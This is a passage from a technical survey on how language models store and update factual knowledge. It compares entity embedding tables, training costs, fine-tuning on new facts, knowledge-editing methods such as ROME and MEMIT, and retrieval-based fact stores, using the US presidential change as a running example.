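Entities as Experts beat T5, a model 30 times its size, but it lost that lead after T5 received extra training on the names and dates in Wikipedia. Entities as Experts has about 256 million of its parameters in a table of a million entities, and it reads only a few of those entities at a time. Using the 10 best-matching entity vectors for each mention instead of 100 lowered its score on the TriviaQA development set by 0.1 points.

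The two models' tasks differed slightly. T5 writes its answer word by word, while Entities as Experts picks an entity from its table. It therefore can't answer with a date, a number or an entity outside the table, and about 15% of the development questions had answers that Févry and colleagues couldn't match to a Wikipedia entity. On the other questions, the table helps because every choice is a real name. When asked which Doctor Who villain Roger Delgado, Anthony Ainley and Eric Roberts had played, T5-11B produced the made-up name "Mr. Daleks", while Entities as Experts correctly chose the Master, whom its training text mentions only 38 times.

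The training text differed too. T5 was trained mainly on general web pages, and Entities as Experts on Wikipedia, which has articles on most TriviaQA answers. *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test, which trained two similar models on Wikipedia, one with a table of a million entities and one without. The model with the table, EDMem, can also write free text. Both models were trained to fill in hidden names. On TriviaQA, the model without the table scored 27.5, while EDMem scored 42.2, or 46.2 when it had to choose candidate entities first. On Natural Questions, where fewer answers are entities, the free-text score rose only from 26.0 to 29.1.

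The table's extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. Févry and colleagues trained a version of their model with the same table but without the Wikipedia links that show which entity a mention refers to. When they hid linked names in Wikipedia text, this version correctly predicted 46.9% of the hidden tokens, compared with 45.0% for a model without a table and 56.9% for the version trained with the links.

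These results favour entity tables for small models and questions about entities. They are not evidence for knowledge-base triples, because both models learned their vectors from Wikipedia text.

### KALM: entities in a GPT-2-style model

*Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (Rosset, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) adds entities to a model that predicts the next word, as most current models do. The model, KALM, uses a dictionary of names instead of an entity linker. A program searches the text for names of up to four words and assigns each one its most common meaning, so "Washington" gets the same entity in every sentence. KALM learns a vector of 300 numbers for each of 1.4 million entities and adds it to the vector of every token in the entity's name. The Transformer layers are the same as GPT-2's.

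During training, KALM predicts both the next word and the next entity. For each linked position, the program picks one wrong entity, and the loss falls as the model scores the right entity higher than the wrong one. Half of the wrong entities are close to the right one in TransE's space, which makes them harder to rule out. After training, KALM uses only its word predictions to write text, but it still needs the dictionary and the entity table to process its input.

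Rosset and colleagues trained KALM and their own GPT-2 models on the same 30 billion tokens of web text:

| Model | Parameters in layers | Parameters in embedding tables | LAMA, T-REx facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 90 million | 38 million | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| KALM Base | 90 million | 458 million | 26.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 304 million | 51 million | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| KALM Large | 304 million | 471 million | 28.1 | 11.7 |
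| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.46 billion | 80 million | 25.1 | 17.8 |

The KALM paper concludes that the entity signals help about as much as doubling the number of layers. That holds if you count only the layers, which is a reasonable measure of computing because looking up a vector takes almost no time. It doesn't hold for memory. KALM Base has 548 million parameters and GPT-2 Large only 355 million, yet GPT-2 Large did better on TriviaQA. On the T-REx facts in the LAMA test, KALM Base beat both GPT-2 Large and the 1.5-billion-parameter model. LAMA rewards guesses that fit the subject, and an entity vector may make such guesses easier.

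Some of the benefit came from training the model to predict entities. A 12-layer version that received entities but didn't have to predict them scored 4.5 on TriviaQA, and its gain over GPT-2 was a little under half of KALM Base's.

### What it costs to teach facts through text

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them go into the prediction and four into working out how to change the parameters. Suppose a graphics card sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for a modern data-centre card. The earlier example of 50-token biographies then costs:

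| Model and repetition | Biographies stored | Card-hours | Card-seconds per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 100 exposures | 147 million | 21,000 | 0.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, 100 exposures | 294 million | 86,000 | 1 |
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 exposures | 294 million | 430,000 | 5 |

Each exposure runs through the whole network, so teaching the same fact to a larger model takes more computing. At a trillion parameters, 100 exposures to one biography would take 75 card-seconds. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of this extra computing. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that the computing needed for training depends on the parameters active for each token, while the others add capacity with almost no extra computing.

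Adding part of a knowledge base as text takes far less compute than pretraining on ordinary text. Writing each of KELM's 45 million triples in 100 ways would produce about 39 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1,100 card-hours, and generating them with a model of the same size would add at least a third to that. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes about 440,000 card-hours.

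Training a model to memorise all of Wikidata would take about 60 million card-hours, assuming ten tokens per triple and 100 passes. This is for the trillion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues estimate would be needed for 15 billion triples. Fewer passes wouldn't reduce the computing enough, because their models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35. Basareh and colleagues note that longer training might improve on the estimated model size, but ten times as many passes would reduce the total computing only if the model could then be less than a tenth of the size.

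### What linked entities cost

The most visible drawback of linked entities is the storage they need. Zhang and colleagues' table for ERNIE has 5.04 million vectors of 100 numbers each, or 504 million numbers, more than four times the network's 114 million parameters. At four bytes per number, the table takes up 2 gigabytes. The 24.3 million triples used to compute the TransE vectors would fit into 0.3 gigabytes as plain lists of identifiers, and a list returns each fact exactly, which the vectors don't. A table for all 120 million Wikidata items would need 12 billion numbers, which is still small compared with the largest language models.

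The vectors themselves take little computation. For each triple, TransE adjusts about four vectors of 100 numbers. A thousand passes over ERNIE's triples take roughly as much arithmetic as training a 7-billion-parameter model on a single biography 100 times, although moving the vectors in and out of memory makes the work slower than this suggests. Vectors trained along with the model take more computation. For example, Févry and colleagues' model compares every mention with all million entities during training.

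Linking the training text takes relatively little compute if the linker is small. Running a linker the size of the smaller BERT over 15 trillion tokens would take about 2,300 card-hours, less than 1% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. A linker with 8 billion parameters would add about a third to the training compute. A dictionary like KALM's takes almost no compute but ignores context. Most of these models also need the linker at inference time.

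A knowledge base needs people as well as computing. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, so its upkeep doesn't appear in a model developer's budget, but a company that wants entries for its own products or customers has to pay for editors and a schema. Extra computing also won't supply facts that nobody has entered.

The table and a small linker add little computing to a large model, so computing alone doesn't rule out linked entities. The experiments with ERNIE, KALM and Entities as Experts are too small to show whether linked entities would still improve a model that has learned from trillions of tokens.

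### Choosing the text more carefully

Training corpora have gaps too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex looked for them while developing a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Yandex found that a smaller model that could search the web did much better on short factual questions than a larger one that couldn't, which showed that the missing facts were available online. The report doesn't give the two models' sizes or scores, so readers can't calculate how many parameters search replaces.

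The Yandex team then checked whether the most useful pages were in the training corpus, and only 35% were. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw collection, and the other 41% had never been in it. As a result, the team began to treat factual web pages as a separate part of the corpus, with their own selection process.

The team doubled the raw collection and trained classifiers to find pages with useful facts. A classifier with 8 billion parameters found good pages that a smaller one rejected, but running it on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. By the six-operations rule, that is about as much compute as pre-training the finished model on its 17.5 trillion tokens, assuming similar GPUs. The team used lighter filters first, so the large classifier processed only about 5% of the pages. This kept about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the compute.

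The team also used language models to rewrite the pages in new styles and to generate question-and-answer pairs. In a small experiment on encyclopedia pages, repeating the original text scored 59.5%, while combining it with rewrites and questions scored 66.4%. Questions alone added 0.1 points. The sources they rewrote included a factual knowledge base built for Yandex's search engine, so a knowledge base did contribute as a source of text.

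At first, the gains didn't carry over to longer training. In a larger corpus, each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text, and more passes over the same corpus didn't help. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models use their limited capacity for other data and fail to learn facts that appear below a certain frequency. The team then rewrote about 30% of the factual collection. In a short run, this raised the score on HardMultiQA, their harder test of Russian-language facts, by about 3 points.

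Several versions of the model were trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, to separate the effect of the text from other changes. The new text raised the HardMultiQA score from 51.2 to 56.1 with the same network and training settings. Changes to the network added 1.9 points, and better training settings added another 2.0.

The finished model scored 67.9% on HardMultiQA, compared with 65.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters. On the English-language TriviaQA, it scored 79.0%, compared with 89.4% for the DeepSeek model. Better text can evidently make up for a smaller model on the topics the text covers, but it doesn't improve factual knowledge everywhere. The Russian results may also overstate how good Yandex's model is, because the company built both the test and the corpus around what its users ask.

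### A separately trained memory

Another approach gives facts their own parameters without using a knowledge base. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained a second language model to serve as a memory for an existing one. They first built an index of 207 billion positions in a large text corpus. For each position, a program found the most similar passages elsewhere and recorded which words followed them. The memory learned to predict these words without access to the index. In use, both models read the same text, and the system blends their predictions:

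p(next word) = (1 − α) · p_model + α · p_memory

The weight α sets how much the memory contributes.

A Pythia model with 410 million parameters averaged 29.9 on 17 tests. Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter memory raised its average to 37.3. The model and memory together have 39% fewer parameters than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which scored about the same. But an ordinary Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 36.3, so most of the improvement comes from adding a much larger model.

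The saving in parameters didn't reduce the computing needed for training either. The memory started from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and then processed another 300 billion tokens, as many as Pythia's original training used. By the six-operations rule, training the small model and its memory took nearly a fifth more computing than training Pythia-12B, not counting the index.

It is unclear whether two components together answer factual questions better than one larger ordinary model. On TriviaQA, two 1.4-billion-parameter components scored 10.1, while a single 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 8.3. At the largest size, two 6.9-billion-parameter components scored 25.6, below Pythia-12B's 26.8, even though the pair had more parameters. The pair did have a better average over all tests.

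The method made a clearer difference in specialised fields. Adding a 1.7-billion-parameter memory trained on biology texts raised the score of a Qwen3 model of the same size from 5.4 to 23.2 on a biology test. Replacing the memory with an ordinary model trained on the same texts with the same amount of computing gave 13.0, so how the memory is trained matters, at least for a narrow subject.

### Why linked entity vectors did not become standard

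Experiments give some reasons why large models don't usually include linked entity vectors. Vectors computed from triples brought almost no lasting benefit once Févry and colleagues let the model adjust them. In Fu and colleagues' tests, random entities often worked as well as the right ones. Salient span masking also raised T5's score above that of Entities as Experts without adding a table or requiring a linker when the model is used. Early designs couldn't write free text, but EDMem overcame this in 2022, so it can't be the whole explanation.

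Other explanations are plausible but untested. The benefit may shrink as models grow and learn more about common entities from text. KALM's gain on T-REx facts fell from 10.3 points in the smaller version to 7.8 in the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Developers also want models to write code and solve math problems, tasks that depend less on entities. They may prefer to use parameters for experts, which can help with any kind of text, and rely on search for rare facts.

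Developers are still working on lookup tables, however. Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, built one called Engram that needs no entity linker. It uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors, so "Bob Dylan" retrieves the same ones wherever it appears. Because different token sequences can share a vector, the network compares what it retrieves with the context and reduces the influence of vectors that don't fit. At the lookup stage, Engram can't tell apart two people with the same name or connect "the singer" to Dylan. But it works on any text, including code, and doesn't need a knowledge base entry for each entity.

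Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram to a mixture-of-experts model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. Engram raised the score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, by 3.4 points, and on the reasoning test BBH by 5.0 points. The researchers think the early layers no longer have to assemble names from tokens because Engram's table supplies them, much as Févry and colleagues had argued for entity vectors. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Even a table of 100 billion parameters could stay in a computer's ordinary memory and slow the model by less than 3%.

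*NGM* (2026) lists other recent models with similar tables, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Work on knowledge-base vectors also continues, as in *AtlasKV* (2025), which feeds vectors made from triples into the attention layers of an already trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of these studies compares an entity table with an Engram-style table or additional experts at the same size, with the same training text and amount of computation. So linked entities may still improve large models, and developers may simply have found other methods easier to use.

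## What does it cost to change facts the model already holds?

Many facts change after a model has learned them. In January 2025, for example, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president of the United States, the country's head of government. In Wikidata, an editor adds an end date to Biden's entry in that role and a new entry for Trump. A language model trained on older text is harder to correct, because the change should alter some of its answers and leave others alone:

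| Question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Which office does Donald Trump hold? | None | President |
| Who is the vice-president? | Kamala Harris | JD Vance |
| Who is married to the president? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump |
| Who was president in 2022? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| What is the capital of the United States? | Washington | Washington |

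The vice-president needs a separate edit in Wikidata too. The president's spouse doesn't, because a program can find her by following the link from the country to the president and then the link from the president to the spouse. A language model may have memorised "the president's wife, Jill Biden" as a separate fact, which would need its own edit.

### Retraining and replay

The most thorough method is to collect newer text and retrain from scratch. By the earlier estimate, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 440,000 card-hours. Because the new text also mentions the vice-president and the president's spouse, one run covers those facts along with everything else that has changed. But the corpus still contains pages from Biden's term and Trump's first term, so the model has to learn from dates and context which statements are current.

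Continued pre-training takes less computing than retraining from scratch, but the new text can make the model forget older facts. Developers limit this by mixing some of the old text into the new, a method called replay. *TiC-LM* (2025) tested such methods on 114 successive collections of web pages, given to the model one at a time. With replay and a suitable learning rate, continued pre-training was competitive with retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computing in total.

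Replay has a drawback for facts that have changed. Pages from 2023 help the model retain the capital, but they also contain the outdated fact that Biden is president. Developers would have to filter such pages, date them, or make sure newer pages outnumber them.

Training the model on a new fact takes very little computing. By the earlier estimate, 100 exposures take about half a second on one graphics card, or one second if the developer adds the same amount of old text. Changing the fact without damaging the rest of the model is harder.

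### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer could skip the web pages and fine-tune the model on questions and answers, such as "Who is the president of the United States?" and "Donald Trump". In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a model's other answers. They made questions from Wikidata triples and first checked which answers Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew. For each question, they gave the model ten prompts, collected 17 answers to each, and classed the fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

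The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when test accuracy peaked, it still got most of the unknown facts wrong, and they had done little harm. As it learned them, it gave more and more wrong answers to the test questions. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

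K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model answers correctly, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it answers correctly. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early avoids most of this loss but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

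Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to avoid most of the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. The remedy, called self-distillation, adds a second term to the loss:

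loss = prediction loss + divergence from an earlier copy

The earlier copy is the same model after one pass through the known facts. The second term grows as the new model's word probabilities move away from the copy's. With this term, accuracy on the other facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the term. Running the copy adds about a third to the computing, by the six-operations rule.

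Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting. When they taught the model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A shortage of capacity would have caused forgetting in both cases, so new facts seem to do harm mainly when the model represents them similarly to old ones. This could be a problem when teaching the model about a new president, who has much in common with other politicians.

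Updating only the feed-forward layers taught the model 94% of the unknown facts and caused the usual forgetting, while updating only the attention layers taught it 1% and caused almost no forgetting. This is further evidence that feed-forward layers store most facts.

Some facts are easier to add than others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the identification codes of 800 medical terms. The model saw each question in five wordings over 20 passes, or 100 exposures per code. The share of codes it had learned rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. It needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code that it had produced at least once in 50 attempts before fine-tuning, compared with 11.4 for other codes. A model that has read about Trump's first term may therefore need less training to name him as president than to name a newcomer.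 But the models in these three studies were taught facts they had not yet learned, and replacing a well-known answer such as "Joe Biden" may be harder.

### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing calculates the change to the parameters directly. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes a single feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

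ROME takes the matches between the layer's input and all its keys, f(x·kᵢ) in the earlier formula, and treats them as one long vector, which it calls k. The values form the columns of a matrix W, so the layer's output is simply Wk. To make Trump the president, ROME works in three steps:

1. It finds the vector k that stands for the United States. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "the United States", records the matches at the last token of the name, and averages them.
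2. It finds an output v that produces the new answer. Starting from the current output, it adjusts v until the model completes "The president of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The United States is a", which helps to protect its other knowledge of the country.
3. It changes W so that k now produces v:

new W = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

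The matrix C records which keys often occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v, so the edit succeeds by construction. For any other key k′, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

share of the change = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If Canada's key has a share of 0.1, the output for Canada moves by a tenth of the change meant for the United States. C keeps these shares small for common keys but can't make them all zero.

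In a test with 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well (99.6%), but gave the new answer to only 47.2% of reworded questions.

### How MEMIT changes many facts

An election changes more than one fact, and ROME handles them one at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits thousands together. It first finds a suitable output for each fact, much as ROME does. It then spreads the necessary change over several layers, for example layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. In each layer it looks for the change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

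‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K and V hold the keys and desired outputs of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of text the model should continue to process as before. The number λ sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. The solution is

Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V − WK is the gap between the desired and current outputs. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts small errors in exchange for handling a whole batch at once.

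According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours for GPT-J (about 3.2 seconds per fact) and 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model that ran at lower precision (about 1.3 seconds per fact). The edited model runs as fast as before.

Editing a fact with MEMIT does not edit its reverse. After an edit to "The president of the United States is", the developer needs another for "Donald Trump holds the office of". Edits to the president and the vice-president also conflict, because both facts are about the United States and so have almost the same key but need different outputs. If two keys are identical but their outputs differ, the formula gives the average of the two outputs.

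### Edits that arrive one after another

Facts keep changing, and repeated edits can ruin a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited with ROME and MEMIT first lost some facts gradually and then collapsed. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues explained why it matters whether facts are edited all at once or one by one. They edited 10,000 facts in Llama 3 8B both ways. The batch edit still worked well, but one-by-one editing failed after about 2,000 facts, both with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge.

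When MEMIT makes one edit at a time, it doesn't take earlier edits into account, so the changes can pile up. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the edited weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit on the weights' size grows only with the logarithm of that number, and for a batch edit it doesn't grow at all.

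They then derived a way to get the batch result from single edits. It amounts to keeping two running sums:

A = λK₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

B = r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + …

Here r is the gap between a new fact's desired output and the output of the original weights. Each edit adds one term to each sum, and the new weights are W₀ + BA⁻¹. The match is exact only when the edited layers don't affect each other's keys, but the method also worked well in other cases.

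With this version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B gave these results on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question answered as intended | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Reworded question answered as intended | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Answer to an unrelated question preserved | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU exam questions | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model kept its general abilities, so repeated editing doesn't necessarily destroy a model. But only about half of the edits worked when the prompt was reworded. On another dataset, ZsRE, 84.5% of edits still worked with reworded prompts after 10,000 edits. These measures don't cover facts that depend on the edited one.

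Presidents also change repeatedly. If the developer adds the next president to the two sums, the old and new outputs share one key, and the formula again gives their average. To avoid this, the developer would have to record the old edit and subtract it first.

### What else an edit can damage

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why even a small edit may do wide damage. A layer's vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in the strongest direction is about 4 million times that in the weakest. The study measures the effect of an edit as

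relative change = shift caused by the edit / usual size of the signal in that direction

A shift too small to matter in a strong direction can be many times larger than the whole signal in a weak one. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they were trained on. After repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes were associated with less reliable edits, but AlphaEdit showed no clear link. The theory also doesn't show that the model uses its weakest directions for anything important, and Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that others should test.

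Their experiments are more direct. Earlier tests often checked only whether the model preferred the right next words. Ren and colleagues let the models write their answers and had another model judge them. These are results for a version of Llama 8B trained to reason step by step, using questions from ZsRE. SCR leaves the model unchanged and gives it the relevant new fact as text:

| Method | Edited fact, single edit | Edited fact, many edits | Dependent facts, many edits | Unrelated questions, many edits |
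|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit still worked after repeated edits, but it seldom updated facts that depended on the edited ones. The edits also roughly halved the model's score on unrelated questions, from an already low 15.5 to 8.0.

When edited models reasoned step by step, they also sometimes began with the new answer, then returned to the old one or made up an explanation to connect the two. When asked about the president, such a model might answer "Trump" and then generate a page of facts about the Biden administration.

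Ren and colleagues conclude that methods that change parameters consistently damage a model's core abilities. Liu and colleagues' later results show that this is too broad for general abilities, at least with batch-equivalent editing. Edited models still do poorly on facts that depend on the edited one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) gives the president's spouse and vice-president as examples. Its program finds rules in a knowledge graph, such as that spouses often share a citizenship, and a language model writes questions from them. Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large had an F1 of 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on the related questions. ROME's results were mixed, and its edits hardly worked, with an F1 of at most 16.4. Some of the questions also look unrelated to any edit, so this benchmark adds little to Ren and colleagues' findings, which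 came from newer models.

### Correcting a model with linked entities

ERNIE links entities in text to a knowledge base, but it represents them with fixed TransE vectors. Correcting the knowledge base therefore has no effect on the model until someone computes new vectors.

Running TransE again from scratch could change every entity's coordinates. TransE's loss depends only on distances between points, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change straight-line distances. In the earlier example, Dylan was at (0, 1). A second run might put him at (1, 0), with everything else rotated to match. The new table would be as good as the old one, but ERNIE's layers were trained on the old coordinates, so they would process every entity incorrectly.

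The developer can instead start from the old vectors and train them on the new triple. This changes the vectors for the United States and Trump, but also the vector for the relation "head of government", which the model uses for every country, so correcting the American entry can also affect the French one. The developer also has to remove the old triple, because TransE doesn't represent dates and training would otherwise fit the vectors to both presidents.

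Pons, Escolano and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding*, call this kind of damage representation drift. They also describe a second kind, entity interference, which can occur even if the old vectors don't change. Adding "capital of" to the vector for Paris should lead to France, but a newly added entity may be closer to that point and be returned instead. Earlier evaluations missed this because they ranked only the entities that existed when the fact was first learned. Including the new ones showed that published scores had been up to 25% too high. The problem matters for growing knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which went from 40 million entities in 2018 to 90 million in 2021.

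Trump already has a row in such a table, but a political newcomer or a new cabinet may not. In *Improving Continual Learning of Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Informed Initialization*, Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025) give a new entity a starting vector based on existing entities of the same class, so a new politician would start near other politicians. This reduced both forgetting and training time. Methods that keep all vectors in line with a changing graph often still need retraining on some of the old data, according to *Multi-Faceted Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding for Semantic-Aware Link Prediction* (2026).

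Even a perfect new vector may not change ERNIE's answer, because ERNIE also learned from text and its ordinary parameters can still hold the old fact. LUKE and Entities as Experts learned their entity vectors from text, so correcting a triple doesn't change them. Updating them requires further training on new text, with the same risk of forgetting as in any other model.

Researchers have tested drift, interference and starting vectors only by using the vectors to complete missing triples. Any claim about how a language model would behave with the updated vectors is an inference from how these models work. In experiments, mLUKE kept much of its gain when it received no entities, so a network could plausibly retain an old fact even with an updated vector. Researchers could test this directly by replacing one entity's vector in a trained ERNIE and asking the model about the changed fact.

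### Two tests on real changes

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared updating methods on 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. The facts come from ten fields, including government leadership, company executives and sports transfers. All the models had stopped learning before 2024. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Before 2024 (111 questions) | One date (513) | Several dates (218) | Several entities (59) |
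|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Simple lookup | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

ROME and MEMIT made the model perform worse than it did with no update, even on the facts they were meant to add. WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some parameters, did no harm but taught the model almost nothing. The edited model answered "Elon Musk" whenever the researchers asked who was the world's richest person, whatever the date. An edit that makes Trump president could similarly cause the model to answer "Trump" when asked who was president in 2022.

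LoRA freezes the model and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. It was by far the best of the methods that change or add parameters, but it lowered the model's score on older facts by about 11 points. The model also failed on questions that required listing everyone who had held a position during a period, although it had learned many of the individual facts.

The last two systems look up facts in a database. Simple lookup scored low on older questions because the model was instructed to answer only from the facts it found, and the database started in 2024, so the score doesn't show that the model forgot anything. Chronos, the researchers' own system, sorts the facts by date and lets the model add earlier facts from its training.

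The test somewhat understates how well editing can work, because it used ROME and MEMIT with standard settings and did not include the batch-equivalent method, which appeared later. But that method doesn't solve the problem of facts that have different correct answers for different dates.

In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) tested replay over a longer period, using 24 monthly sets of updates from Wikidata. They contain 4,739 changes in total, most of them about which team an athlete plays for. Each month, Llama 3.2 1B learned that month's changes, then answered multiple-choice questions about all changes so far and about facts that had stayed the same. Without replay, it correctly answered an average of 65.7% of the questions about changed facts.

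Choi compared two ways of replaying old changes. One retrains a LoRA module every month on everything since the start. The other retrains a large module on everything only every six months, and uses a small one for the months in between. The rank of a module determines how many parameters it has:

| Method | Changed facts | Changed facts, reworded | Unchanged facts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
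| Monthly replay, rank 8 | 84.6% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 2,062 seconds |
| Monthly replay, rank 72 | 97.9% | 94.7% | 68.2% | 2,230 seconds |
| Six-monthly replay, ranks 64 and 8 | 88.5% | 81.4% | 64.6% | 586 seconds |

The larger module learned far more of the changed facts but lowered accuracy on facts that had not changed. A developer who updates the name of a country's president this way would therefore also have to check that the model still gives the right capital.

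Replaying less often saves computing because each replay trains on all the changes so far. Over two years, monthly replay means training on 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 months' worth of changes. Replaying every six months means 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60, plus about 24 for the small module, or about 84 in total. Monthly replay should therefore take about 3.6 times as much computing, which is close to the measured 3.5. Both methods need more computing as the history grows.

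The timing of the test can also determine which method appears better. In month 23, monthly replay at rank 8 was 4.9 points ahead of the six-monthly method. One month later, just after the large module was retrained, monthly replay was 13.1 points behind. A developer who tests only on the day of an update would miss the errors that build up before the next one.

Even the slowest run in the table took less than half a second of computing per changed fact on an ordinary graphics card. The test used a small model and short statements, and it did not fully handle facts that change more than once. In the same experiment, a model that looked up the changes in an index answered 99.9% of the questions about them correctly without any training, but its score on unrelated trivia fell by five points.

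## What changes when facts are kept outside the parameters?

In both tests on real changes, looking facts up worked better than changing the parameters. But the models in those tests had already learned the old facts in pre-training and could still use them. Some researchers therefore give the model an external fact store during training, so that it learns to rely on the store.

### A table of triples that can be edited

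An early design of this kind, *Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020), adds a table of 1.54 million Wikidata triples to Entities as Experts, the model that learns a vector for each of a million entities. The table groups triples by subject and relation, so the entry for (Charles Darwin, born in) points to the United Kingdom. Each entry has a vector computed from the vectors of its subject and relation.

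To answer "Where was Charles Darwin born?", the model adds a blank to the end of the question. It turns the network's vector at the blank into a query and finds the entry that matches it best. If the entry lists several objects, the model averages their vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the question. It then combines the result with its own prediction:

answer vector = λ·c + (1 − λ)·f

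Here c is the vector the network computed from the text, f is the vector from the fact table, and λ is the model's estimated probability that the table has no relevant fact. The model answers with the entity whose vector best matches the combined vector.

The table raised accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of quiz questions, from 53.4% to 63.3%. An editor can also add or change a triple without retraining the model, as long as the model already has vectors for the entities and relation in that triple.

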